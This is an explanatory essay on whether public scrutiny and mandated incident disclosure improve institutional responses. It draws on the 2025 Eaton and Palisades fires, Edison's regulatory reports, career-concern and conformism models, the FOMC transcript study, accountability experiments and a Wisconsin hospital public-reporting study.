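# Public scrutiny, mandated transparency and how institutions respond to incidents

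## Forms of scrutiny and what counts as a better response

Scrutiny is the observation of an institution by outsiders who can damage its reputation, such as reporters, residents, legislators and courts. Some scrutiny of an emergency or failure comes from outsiders who go looking, and some comes from mandated disclosure, a legal duty to reveal an incident or a performance record to the public or to named parties. Incident response covers everything the institution does about the incident, from detecting and containing it to notifying people, investigating, and changing its practice. Most of the evidence on whether scrutiny improves the response, or only makes it look better, comes from fire, ambulance, police and disaster agencies, which have long faced this question. It is newer for developers of AI systems, who now have their own incident-reporting laws.

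### One fire, five kinds of exposure

The Eaton fire started shortly after 6 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in a canyon above Altadena, an unincorporated town in Los Angeles County. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses, according to KIRO 7's *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*. The Palisades fire was already burning on the other side of the county, and aircraft could fly for only about the first half hour because of the wind, according to Los Angeles County's synopsis of its first review.

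Live press coverage came first. Anyone with a phone could watch the flames, and reporters soon began reconstructing events. The NZ Herald carried a reconstruction in which residents reported the first sign of the Eaton fire at 6:10 p.m. and the first evacuation order followed at 7:26, after people had begun leaving on their own. For the Palisades fire, PBS's *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades Fire* (2025) carried an Associated Press analysis of scanner recordings within eleven days. Such coverage gives the public whatever a camera or radio can pick up within hours or days, but it mostly misses what commanders knew. Responding to reporters also takes staff time. In LAFD's *Data Requests for the Palisades Fire* (2025), the city fire department asked them for patience while it fought the fire and directed them to a public-records address.

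A published response-time score summarizes many incidents in one number. The agency, or whoever oversees it, uses the dispatch log to calculate how long crews took to reach each call, then publishes the average or the share of calls reached within a target time. Officials and voters usually see the score months later, for a whole district or year. The Eaton fire would count as one call among thousands, and the score would leave out its 19 deaths.

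Southern California Edison, the electric utility, answered to the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *Resolution ESRB-12* (2024), adopted nineteen days before the fire, requires a utility to notify commission staff within two hours of a reportable incident, or four outside working hours, and to send a written report within 20 business days. An incident can be reportable if it involves death, injury or damage of $200,000 or more, or if it prompts a government inquiry into whether the utility's equipment caused a wildfire. News coverage can also make an incident reportable if the outlet has a daily circulation or following of at least 25,000 and someone at least alleges that the equipment was responsible.

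Edison's first report reached the commission two days after ignition. Pimentel (2025), a manager at the company, gave the cause as unknown and entered "Yes" for media coverage. He wrote that insurers' lawyers had sent notices to preserve evidence and that online publications seemed to link Edison's equipment to the fire, but that the company did not believe the incident otherwise met the reporting requirements. He also wrote that the energized lines through the area had shown no anomaly until more than an hour after the fire began.

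In the more informative supplement of 27 January, Pimentel (2025) disclosed that a fault on a distant line at about 6:11 p.m. had briefly raised the current on the same energized lines, within their design limits, and that one of the three towers near the suspected origin carried a line no longer in service. Edison had also just learned from a New York Times article of a surveillance video that appeared to show two flashes in the canyon. Eighteen months later, fire investigators attributed the fire to electrical arcing on the out-of-service tower, which the earlier reassurance about energized lines had not covered, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Edison tower caused deadly Eaton fire that devastated Altadena, long-awaited investigation finds* (2026).

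Notices to the people at risk went out much faster and contained much less information. On 8 January, Kinneloa Irrigation District, a small water supplier, issued *DO NOT DRINK* (2025), which warned customers that lost pressure might have let benzene and other volatile chemicals into the pipes, and that boiling the water would not help. The district had no test results yet. The Los Angeles Times' *Why water advisories are triggered after a fire emergency* counts eight districts that issued such advisories after the two fires, and describes the advisories as state-mandated. Within a day or so, such a notice gives households an instruction, but no account of who was at fault.

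The release of internal records took sixteen months. On 18 May 2026 Los Angeles County published *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which its fire department had requested from Citygate Associates. The consultants found "no failure" by commanders to order evacuations west of Lake Avenue sooner, because commanders learned only at about 2:18 a.m. that the fire had spread into northwestern Altadena. The orders went out by 3:25 a.m. Eighteen of the 19 people who died were in west Altadena. Within two weeks of the report, the Los Angeles Times published *West Altadena rescue came nearly 4 hours before evacuations ordered* (2026), based on 911 logs it had obtained. At 11:38 the previous evening, a sheriff's deputy had answered a call from a woman in west Altadena asking for help leaving, and within minutes had logged that her address had gone to the command post.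 The sheriff's department replied that active fire did not threaten her house at that hour.

Old records can also help the institution. Field staff recalled that shortly before midnight they had urged evacuating the foothills as far west as La Cañada, and an after-action report (an institution's written account of how it handled an incident and what it should change) repeated this. Citygate then found text messages from 11:30 and 11:32 p.m. that named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, to the east. McChrystal Group, which had written the earlier report, amended the paragraph in its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) but left its findings unchanged. The texts do not show what anyone said in the phone call just before them.

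### What a better response could mean

People judge whether exposure helps by at least six different outcomes, and much of their disagreement comes from not saying which one they mean.

Speed is the time from a call, or from ignition, to some defined step, and the choice of step affects the result. The Los Angeles Times' *LAFD could have had at least 10 engines patrolling Palisades hills* (2025) reports that an engine was still driving toward the smoke eleven minutes after the first Palisades call. The NZ Herald account has firefighters arriving after about 20 minutes. LAFD's *AARR Fact Sheet* states that ground and air resources "arrived within minutes" and that water drops began within ten. These accounts can nearly be reconciled, since a helicopter's arrival and an engine's arrival are different steps, and "within minutes" could include twenty minutes.

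Where resources go is a separate matter. *California launches civil rights probe into botched evacuations in historically Black Altadena* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts reporters' findings that west Altadena had late alerts and fewer firefighting resources than the more affluent east side. Citygate Associates attributed the distribution to triage, because homes in the east burned first, and found no sign that race, age or income had guided it. Most people ultimately care about how much harm a response prevented. Nobody can observe that directly, so it has to be estimated from how many people would have died or lost homes under some other response.

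The remaining outcomes concern information and what institutions do with it. Accuracy of the record is how closely the written account matches what happened. Edison's account of the fire changed from "unknown" in January 2025 to an admission that October, when its parent company's chief executive said Edison's equipment was "likely" involved (Pasadena Now, *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Started Fire*, 2025). Willingness to report is whether people who know of an incident, or of a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), tell someone who can use the information. Confidential reporting systems are meant to increase this willingness by keeping the reporter's identity or the report itself from the public.

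Change is lasting if practice still differs once attention has moved on, but people often claim it with little evidence. In December 2026 the state auditor cited delayed alerts, communication failures and planning gaps, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). Earlier reports had made similar findings and recommendations, as Stone noted in *State audit of response to Eaton and Palisades fires echoes earlier reports* (2026). These matching findings corroborate what went wrong on one night in January 2025, but they are little evidence of whether the county would do better now.

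Publishing a response-time score can improve one of these outcomes while worsening another. Suppose a station has one engine and the department publishes the share of calls that its engines reach on time. If the crew spends three hours on an old burn, feeling the ground by hand for heat, the next caller waits for an engine from farther away and the score drops. The score doesn't drop if the crew looks for smoke, sees none and leaves, but any embers are left in the ground. The engine would reach the next caller sooner, so this would not be gaming, which means improving the recorded measure without improving what it was meant to measure.

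A similar short visit took place before the Palisades fire. Firefighters returned to the site of a small earlier fire, which later rekindled, and reported no smoke. They cancelled another engine and cleared the call within 34 minutes, according to a dispatch log described by FireRescue1. The log has no record of a check by hand, though the department had said that its crews made one. There is no evidence that anyone was thinking about a score, so the case illustrates only the harm that clearing a call quickly can do.

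### Three expectations

One expectation is that public exposure makes institutions more careful. An institution that nobody watches can neglect its preparations and conceal its failures with few consequences. Reputational pressure, the fear of looking bad in public apart from any fine or lost customer, gives it a reason not to. The Eaton record supports this expectation. California's attorney general opened a civil rights investigation after a run of press reports and months of pressure from survivors, the Los Angeles Times reported. By Edison's own reading of the rule, press attention and lawyers' notices prompted its first report to the commission.

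The opposite expectation is that a watched institution acts for its audience. The usual motive is blame avoidance, which means choosing actions or words because they reduce the chance of being held responsible. After investigators named its tower, Edison's spokesperson told reporters that "ignition is different from spread". The company had already claimed in lawsuits that county agencies failed to send timely warnings, and the county's lawyer accused it of blaming first responders, according to KIRO 7. In the Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026), a former state emergency official criticised the "defensive tone" of the Citygate investigation.

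These statements were made afterwards by parties concerned about lawsuits, and they do not show that anyone fought the fire worse because of public scrutiny. The more worrying claim is that scrutiny distorts decisions during the emergency, for example by leading officials to send aircraft where the cameras are or to time an evacuation according to which mistake would look worse. Formal models show why a sensible official might do this.

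A third view holds that the result depends on what is disclosed, to whom, and when. If a commander had seen the deputy's log entry before midnight, the evacuation order might have come earlier. An auditor who read it some months later could have used it to rewrite the procedure for passing messages up from the field. Publishing it on a front page in May 2026 could correct the record and shift blame, but it could not help the people who were in west Altadena that night. Audiences also want different things from the same document. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* describes the role of an after-action report as "not to investigate or assign blame", but many survivors wanted someone to do that.

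This third view is probably right, but "it depends" is easy to say. The view is worth holding only if its defenders can name the conditions in advance, in terms specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Comparing incidents that drew press coverage with incidents that did not is not a valid test of whether coverage affects the response, because severe incidents attract both more coverage and more effort. Suppose that out of 100 fires, 20 are severe and get ten engines each, and 80 are mild and get two each. Reporters cover 90% of the severe fires and 10% of the mild ones, and they have no influence on dispatchers. The 26 covered fires would still average about 7.5 engines and the 74 uncovered ones about 2.2, which could be mistaken for evidence that coverage more than triples the response.

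The error can also make coverage look harmful, because a botched response attracts reporters. Late alerts are a large part of why reporters kept covering Altadena for sixteen months. Heavy coverage will therefore tend to accompany poor performance even where it causes none of it. Statisticians can adjust for severity when they can measure it, but datasets rarely record signs of it such as what a dispatcher hears in a caller's voice.

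An incident that nobody sees may never be reported. On 20 October 2025 a de-energized transmission line broke and fell across Interstate 680 in northern California, with no known injuries. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Closure Letters* lists the reason for the report as "Media". If the line had fallen in an empty canyon, done less than $50,000 of damage and drawn no reporter or fire investigator, the utility would not have had to report it. While the commission was drafting the rule, Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric argued against the media criterion. Hans Laetz of KBUU Radio wanted it to be broader, objecting that its numerical thresholds were too high and that counting daily circulation left out radio stations and weekly papers. The commission kept the criterion. Press coverage therefore helps determine which incidents enter the data, so using those data to study the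 effect of press coverage is partly circular.

Counts of incidents have the same weakness. The resolution raised the damage threshold for an immediate report from $50,000 to $200,000, and it lowered the injury threshold from in-patient hospitalization to any medical attention at a hospital or other medical facility. The number of reports could rise or fall the following year even if power lines were just as safe as before. More generally, a rise in recorded incidents after a disclosure law may be due to more accidents or more candid reporting, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

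Researchers would ideally assign scrutiny at random, which they can do in a laboratory but hardly with real incidents such as wildfires. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which a rule or event exposes some institutions to scrutiny and leaves similar ones alone. The California damage threshold could provide one. An incident that did $205,000 of damage and one that did $195,000 are much alike, but the utility must report the larger within hours, while the smaller can wait for a quarterly spreadsheet unless something else triggers a report. If utilities repaired the underlying fault more often just above the threshold than just below it, prompt reporting could well be the cause.

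The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the threshold and nobody can choose which side an incident falls on. The utility makes the damage estimate itself, so a company that wanted to avoid the regulator's attention could lower its estimate from $205,000 to $195,000. A cluster of incidents just under the threshold would suggest such manipulation. A related method uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the response only by changing press coverage. An unrelated story that pushes a fire off the front page might qualify, provided the event it covers does not also tie up the police, roads or officials needed to deal with the fire.

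## Models of how being watched changes decisions

Formal models help researchers work out which motives would be enough to produce the behaviour that critics of publicity describe, and what evidence in the records would rule a motive out. They cannot establish that scrutiny changed what anyone did at a particular fire.

### Working for a reputation

Bengt Holmstrom proved in 1979 that an employer who wants effort from someone, and can tie pay to whatever she observes, never loses by observing more. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) starts from this traditional result in economics.

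Fire chiefs and police commanders seldom have contracts of that kind. They work partly for the next job or promotion, which depends on how able other people think they are. Economists call this motive a career concern, and *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999) gave the standard model of it. In the model, an official's results are the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Nobody knows her ability at the start, including her. Employers use her results to revise their estimate of her ability and set her next wage, so she works harder to raise the estimate. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it, so their estimates are right on average, but an official who stopped making it would look less able than she is.

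A chief raises her effort until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to her future wages. That gain is the sum, over future periods s = 1, 2, 3, …, of βˢ × r / (k + s × r). Here β is the weight she gives to next period's wage relative to this period's, r is how precisely results reveal ability, and k is how precisely employers already know her ability. When outsiders can see her results more clearly, r rises, so every term rises and so does her effort. As k grows over her career, every term shrinks and her effort falls. Suppose employers' first impression of a new chief carries as much information as one incident. Her first incident then moves their estimate halfway towards the result, and her tenth moves it only one eleventh of the way.

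In Holmstrom's model, closer observation of results should produce more preparation, mostly among newcomers. No increase in preparation, or an equal increase among officials with long-settled reputations, would count against the model. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors and found the results qualitatively unchanged. Career motives can do harm when what builds the official's reputation is not what the employer needs, and Holmstrom did not claim that they are always good.

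### Seeing the decision without the result

Prat's paper models judgement, whereas Holmstrom's model is about effort. An official receives private information about which action is right, and abler officials receive better information. If the public sees only the outcome, she does best by acting on her information. If the public sees her action, she also has to consider which action people expect from an able official, and may take it even when her information favours another.

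A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose aircraft would help on 70% of fires. Half of all commanders are able and always know which fires those are. The other half are less able and have a signal that is right 75% of the time. Commanders know which kind they are and care only about looking able. The public sees whether aircraft fly, but never learns whether they helped or would have helped.

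If all commanders followed their signals, the able ones would send aircraft to the 70% of fires where aircraft help. The weaker ones would send them to 60% of fires: three-quarters of those where aircraft help (52.5%) and a quarter of the rest (7.5%). A commander who sends aircraft is then able with probability 70/(70 + 60), or 0.54, and one who holds back is able with probability 30/(30 + 40), or 0.43. Sending aircraft therefore makes a commander look more able, which gives weaker commanders a reason to send them even when their signal is to hold.

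The more often weaker commanders override a hold signal, the less impressive sending becomes. The advantage disappears once they also send aircraft to 70% of fires. They get a hold signal on 40% of fires, so to reach 70% they have to override a quarter of those signals. A hold signal is right 56.25% of the time (22.5 fires out of 40), so overriding it is wrong more often than right, and their accuracy falls from 75% to 73.75%.

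| A weaker commander's 100 fires | Follows every signal | Overrides a quarter of hold signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sent, and aircraft helped | 52.5 | 56.9 |
| Held back, and aircraft would have helped | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| Sent needlessly | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Held back rightly | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 73.75 |

The public also learns less about its commanders. In this equilibrium, those who send and those who hold back are equally likely to be competent, so the public can't infer a commander's competence from the decision.

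If the public also learns whether aircraft would have helped, the problem goes away. Able commanders are never wrong, so any error shows that the commander is a weaker one. A correct decision of either kind raises the probability that the commander is able to 0.57. Weaker commanders therefore want to follow their signals, because that makes them right as often as possible.

A loss of 1.25 points is small, and changing the two percentages never raises it far above 2.5 points. If the weaker commanders' signal is only slightly better than going with the odds, ignoring it does little harm. If the signal is nearly perfect, they already send aircraft almost as often as able commanders do, so they have little need to override it.

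It makes far more difference if officials do not know how able they are, as in Prat's model. With the same numbers, commanders would be right 87.5% of the time on average if they followed their signals. But a commander who held back would reveal a hold signal, however many others overrode theirs, and weaker commanders get hold signals more often. So every commander always sends aircraft, even though hold signals are right three times in four, and average accuracy falls to 70%.

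The loss also depends on which mistake is worse, because overriding a hold signal leads to fewer missed chances but more needless flights. If needless flights are worse, because they risk a crew or take an aircraft from another fire, the accuracy figure understates the harm. But if a missed chance is twice as bad as a needless flight, overriding is an improvement. If each needless flight counts as one unit of harm, overriding reduces the harm from the weaker commander's mistakes over 100 fires from 42.5 units to 39.4. Publishing results would undo that improvement, because it rewards commanders for being right most often, not for avoiding the worst mistakes. Fox and Van Weelden proved in *Costly transparency* that showing results can worsen an expert's decisions when some mistakes are more harmful than others, whereas earlier work had found that it could only improve them.

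Prat's own example is more worrying, because disclosing actions does harm even though the public always sees the results. To apply it to fires, suppose that aircraft help half the time and that half of commanders are able. Able commanders always recognise a fire where aircraft would help, but can only guess on other fires. Weaker commanders guess every time. If the public sees only whether the decision turned out right, all commanders act on their own assessments and are right 5/8 of the time. If the public also sees the decision, sending aircraft can never look worse than holding back, because a commander who holds back when aircraft would have helped is certainly not able, while one who sends them needlessly is as likely to be able as anyone. Commanders therefore stop acting on their own assessments, and accuracy falls to 1/2. In this example, they would continue to act on them under disclosure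 only if able commanders were wrong at most a quarter of the time on fires where aircraft don't help.

Prat wrote that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure", so an institution can safely be more open about its actions when the public is more likely to see the results. He inferred that decisions should stay private until people can see their consequences, citing Sweden, whose freedom of information law does not let citizens obtain information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. In a wildfire, people can see within minutes whether an aircraft is flying, but they may never learn whether a grounded one would have helped. Disputes over grounded air tankers are therefore a natural place to look for conformism.

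It would count against the model if officials moved away from the expected action when only their decisions were visible, or if they conformed just as much once results became easy to see.

### Effort moves to what is measured

An official who has the right information and no wish to look clever may still respond badly to a published score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled someone who divides effort between several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for her time or energy, rewarding the measured task leads her to put less effort into the unmeasured one. The employer may therefore do best to reward the measured task weakly or not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly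 to incentives.

In a simple model, a fire crew splits ten spare hours a week between drills for getting out of the station faster and checking old burns for buried heat. Each activity prevents harm in proportion to the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours do the most good. Five hours on each prevents 4.47 units of harm. If the department publishes turnout times and the crew moves to nine hours of drills and one of checking, the harm prevented by drills rises from 2.24 to 3.00 units, but the total falls to 4.00. If the crew instead uses idle time to increase drills to ten hours and still checks old burns for five, the total rises to 5.40.

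The employer in the model can choose how strong to make the reward. A department that publishes a score has much less control, because reporters and voters decide how much a bad score matters. This makes publication a riskier incentive than a bonus, at least where important work goes unmeasured.

The model predicts that the published measure will improve while neglected tasks get worse, and that the damage will be greatest where the tasks compete most directly for time. Refuting it would require an independent record of the unmeasured work. If that work held steady or improved under a strongly rewarded score, as it would for a crew with idle time, the score did not divert effort from it. Most agencies do not keep such a record. Ambulance services are a partial exception, because hospitals record what happens to some patients regardless of the response-time target.

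### Avoiding blame

In political science, Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that politicians want to escape blame for unpopular actions more than they want credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, an asymmetry he called negativity bias. This bias leads politicians to keep awkward choices off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the decision to someone else, or join whichever side is winning. Christopher Hood extended the idea to public administration in *The Blame Game* (2011), where he grouped such tactics by whether officials try to change how events are presented, who holds responsibility, or which procedures they follow.

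Some evidence suggests that the people who assign blame have this bias. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance. Managers judged this way can lose much more from a bad score than they gain from an excellent one.

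Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which begins before any blame arrives, from reactive blame avoidance. Only the anticipatory kind can distort the response to an incident. Edison's remark about ignition and spread was an example of the reactive kind.

Suppose that failing to evacuate a town threatened by wildfire does ten times as much harm as evacuating it needlessly. An official who weighs only harm should order an evacuation once the chance of the fire arriving exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Now suppose she weighs only blame. If the public would blame her thirty times as much for a missed evacuation as for a needless one, she will give the order at about 3%, and residents will go through many more false alarms. If it would blame her equally for either mistake, she will wait for 50%. In this model, public scrutiny can lead to earlier or later orders,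 depending on which mistake the public punishes more.

That flexibility is a weakness, because it makes either choice easy to explain afterward as the one that attracted less blame. To test the theory, researchers would have to establish beforehand which mistake brings more criticism, for instance from past coverage, and then see whether decisions lean away from that mistake when the press is present. If they don't, or if they lean just as far when nobody is watching, blame avoidance is not the explanation.

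Weaver's theory of blame avoidance and Prat's model also make different predictions about delegation. Asking a superior to decide greatly helps a commander who wants to avoid responsibility, but it doesn't help, and may hurt, one who wants to look able. If decisions moved up the chain of command under scrutiny, that would be evidence for Weaver's theory over Prat's, unless the superior had better information.

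### A test at the Federal Reserve

Institutions usually become more open for reasons related to their performance, which makes these models hard to test. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is unusual because its members did not expect the change. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while the committee was under pressure from a congressman, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed that transcripts of future meetings would be published too. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would lead to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

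*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares meetings from the four years before and after the discovery, using the 19 members serving at the time. It analyzes two parts of each meeting separately, because extra effort should show in the economic discussion, where members presented analysis they had prepared over several weeks, and conformity should show in the policy discussion, where they responded to Greenspan's proposed decision. The paper counts words, questions and numbers, and uses a statistical method that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about.

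On average, members used 53% more numbers in the economic discussion after the change, while in the policy discussion they made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. These averages are weak evidence, because the economy also changed and the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993. The study therefore used Holmstrom's prediction that newcomers care more about their reputations. It compared how members with more and less experience in the Federal Reserve System changed, allowing for each member's habits and for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting. The table gives the estimated extra change for a member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague, as a percentage of the average before the change. It also gives the result of a placebo test that used October 1990 as the date of the change.

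| Measure | Real change, 1993 | Placebo, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +48% | +48% |
| Time on data topics, economic discussion | +24% | −18% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −34% | −19% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −52% | −24% |
| Concentration on a few topics, policy discussion | +9% | −4% |
| Predicted probability of not dissenting, policy discussion | +3.5% | −0.1% |

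All the estimates for 1993 are statistically significant and none of the placebo estimates are. But in the top row, the placebo estimate for the use of numbers in the economic discussion is as large as the real one. Although the paper attributes this to noise, the top row is weak evidence of more preparation by itself. The second row is better evidence, because its placebo estimate has the opposite sign. Newer members also covered topics that differed more from their colleagues' in the economic discussion, as one would expect if they had gathered their own information.

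The evidence for conformity is also mixed. Newer members spoke up less often in the policy discussion, kept to fewer topics and used language that predicted less dissent. The last two effects were almost absent from the placebo. But the 3.5% effect is small, and it was no longer significant when the analysis used 70 topics instead of 40. The same comparison gave no significant result with an earlier record of dissent, which a researcher compiled by reading the transcripts.

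Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring influence, meaning how closely a member's topics matched what others went on to discuss. Newer members' influence rose by 2% to 7% within a meeting and 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. The measure between meetings may overstate the gain in influence, because a member who keeps to the topics everyone is discussing will probably match the next meeting's topics as well. The measure within meetings is less open to this objection because it starts from the economic discussion, where newer members had become less like their colleagues. The researchers did not measure whether interest-rate decisions improved, and they say their findings do not show an improvement.

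The study by Hansen and colleagues supports Holmstrom's prediction about effort and, less firmly, the kind of conformity in Prat's model. Readers of a transcript after five years know how the economy turned out, so the study does not cleanly test the effect of showing actions without results. It counts against some rival models they review, in which experts who know their own ability respond to exposure by taking contrarian positions.

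The paper recommends that central banks publish prepared statements and protect open discussion. It cites the Bank of England, whose rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared positions on the next. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay. Commanders at a fire mostly decide without a script, so the finding about conformity is probably more relevant to them, if it applies outside a committee room at all.

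## Controlled experiments on publicity and accountability

Experimenters can choose at random whom to expose to scrutiny, whereas Hansen and colleagues could not choose which officials were exposed. Psychologists have run such experiments in laboratories for decades, and other researchers have tried them with hospitals and police forces. The laboratory work mostly concerns accountability, the expectation of having to explain and justify a decision to someone else. Accountability overlaps with scrutiny, but outsiders can also watch an official without asking for her reasons.

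### Explaining a decision to someone else

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups of about 40. Everyone gave opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Two groups heard that their answers were confidential and would go to researchers at another institution. The other six expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some knew nothing about that participant's politics, while others heard that he or she was consistently liberal or conservative. Half of the eight groups wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half did so afterwards.

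Tetlock predicted that people who knew their audience's views would take the easy course and shift towards those views. People who did not know them would anticipate objections from several sides if they had not yet taken a position, but would put most of their effort into defending their position if they had. The results supported all three predictions.

The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric got a 1, and one who weighed the victims' point of view against the criminals' and then set conditions got a 5. A high score means the writer considered more sides of the question, which does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Tetlock's earlier experiments came closer to measuring accuracy. They found that people who expected to justify their views were more willing to revise a first impression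 when the evidence contradicted it, and less overconfident when predicting how others would behave.

The finding about commitment matters for inquiries because an official who works out her reasons only when investigators ask has already acted. Commitment can also affect what she does next. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

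Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the conditions under which accountability reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. In an interview carried by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps only when people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and are not pressed to justify what they have already said or done. Few of these conditions probably hold when a fire chief faces reporters, because she can often guess which decision they would condemn and soon has to defend one she has already made.

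A larger review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide. Researchers usually interpret this as a sign of effort, but the delay is a disadvantage when a fire is approaching a town.

Most of these participants were not professionals doing their own jobs, and studies of professionals have had mixed results. Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall, and they did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, held with staff from several advertising agencies.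 Accountability sometimes led the staff to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. They knew whom they had to please, so their behaviour fits Tetlock's prediction for audiences with known views.

What the audience judges also matters. Under process accountability it judges how someone reached a decision, and under outcome accountability it judges only the result. Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* found that reactions to a clear win and to a win that was nearly a loss differed more among people accountable for their process than among people accountable only for results. This could matter for near misses, because a fire chief whose superiors look only at results has little reason to dwell on a fire that stopped one street short of a town. However, the experiment measured reactions,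 not whether people would report a near miss.

In Prat's model, officials conform when outsiders see their actions but not the results. This seems to count against judging officials on process, but the public in the model never hears their reasons. A commander who can show that the wind was too strong for aircraft has a defence that a bare log entry would not give her. Under process accountability, officials may still prefer whatever procedure is easiest to document, even when it doesn't suit the incident. Later experiments have found advantages and drawbacks in both process and outcome accountability, depending on the task.

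### A public report on Wisconsin hospitals

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care together, published a report called *QualityCounts*. It compared 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, with the best performers at the top. The Alliance inserted it in the Madison newspaper, and member employers mailed it to their workers. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) used the report's release to compare publicity with private feedback.

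This study was only partly randomised, though people often describe it as a randomised experiment. The 24 hospitals in the public report were those in the Alliance's area. The researchers randomly assigned Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report, seen only by the hospital itself, or no report. Seven hospitals lacked usable data, which left 115. The comparison between a private report and no report is therefore a true experiment, but any comparison with the public group is between one region and the rest of the state. The groups did not differ significantly in size or past performance, but the Alliance had previously promoted improvement in its area, so its hospitals may have been readier to respond.

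Hibbard and colleagues surveyed the hospitals about nine months later. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed up with two years of state data on patients' outcomes. The table combines the survey and the outcome data. "Low scorers" are hospitals whose obstetric results were worse than expected at the start.

| Result | Public report | Private report | No report |
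|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Cardiac improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 7 of 8 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 11 |
| Low scorers still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

The first three rows are the hospitals' own claims about their efforts, and managers in the public group had the most reason to appear active. The last row avoids this weakness because it comes from patient records that the researchers adjusted for risk. It is also the most striking result, although it covers only 35 hospitals. Some low-scoring hospitals would have improved by chance alone, but that applies to all three groups.

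The study gives good reason to think that publicity prompted the worst performers to improve, but much less reason to think that it generally works better than private feedback. When the researchers averaged the changes across all hospitals and adjusted for size, the public-report and private-report groups had improved by almost the same amount, and both had improved more than the group without a report. The public-report group came out ahead only after the researchers left out one large regional hospital, the only one in that group whose rating had fallen. That hospital had been through the same publicity as the others, so its decline is part of the evidence.

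Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, read the study as showing that reputation drives improvement, and that information alone and the threat of losing patients do not. The managers' answers support the claim about reputation. Managers of hospitals with poor public scores expected the report to hurt their hospital's image, and managers of hospitals with good scores expected it to help, but neither group expected it to change their market share. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before the report and the year after and, as the managers expected, found no shift towards better hospitals or away from worse ones.

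Competition for patients had little chance to influence hospitals in this market, however. More than 85% of the area's doctors belonged to groups that practised at only one hospital, so a patient who wanted a different hospital would usually have needed a different doctor. The Alliance also bought care from all of the hospitals it rated, so some managers may have worried more about a large customer than about the public. The survey could not easily distinguish these concerns.

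The study also allows a rough check for the distortions that the formal models predict. All three groups put most of their effort into pain control, patient restraints and preventing falls. This is mild evidence that publicity did not draw effort away from other work towards the published measures, though a question about priorities would miss a small shift. There was some sign of gaming. Of the hospitals in the public group that explained how their scores would rise, 15% expected the rise to come only from changes in how staff coded cases. Managers in the public group were also the most dismissive of the data, especially those with the worst scores. That looks like the defensiveness Tetlock found in people who had committed themselves, but here it did not prevent improvement.

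Hibbard and colleagues concluded that a public report needs wide distribution, an obvious ranking, and the prospect of another report to follow. The English government's star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services had all three. In Wisconsin, the prospect of a second report may have been enough without the report itself, because the low scorers expected one within two years but the Alliance never published it.

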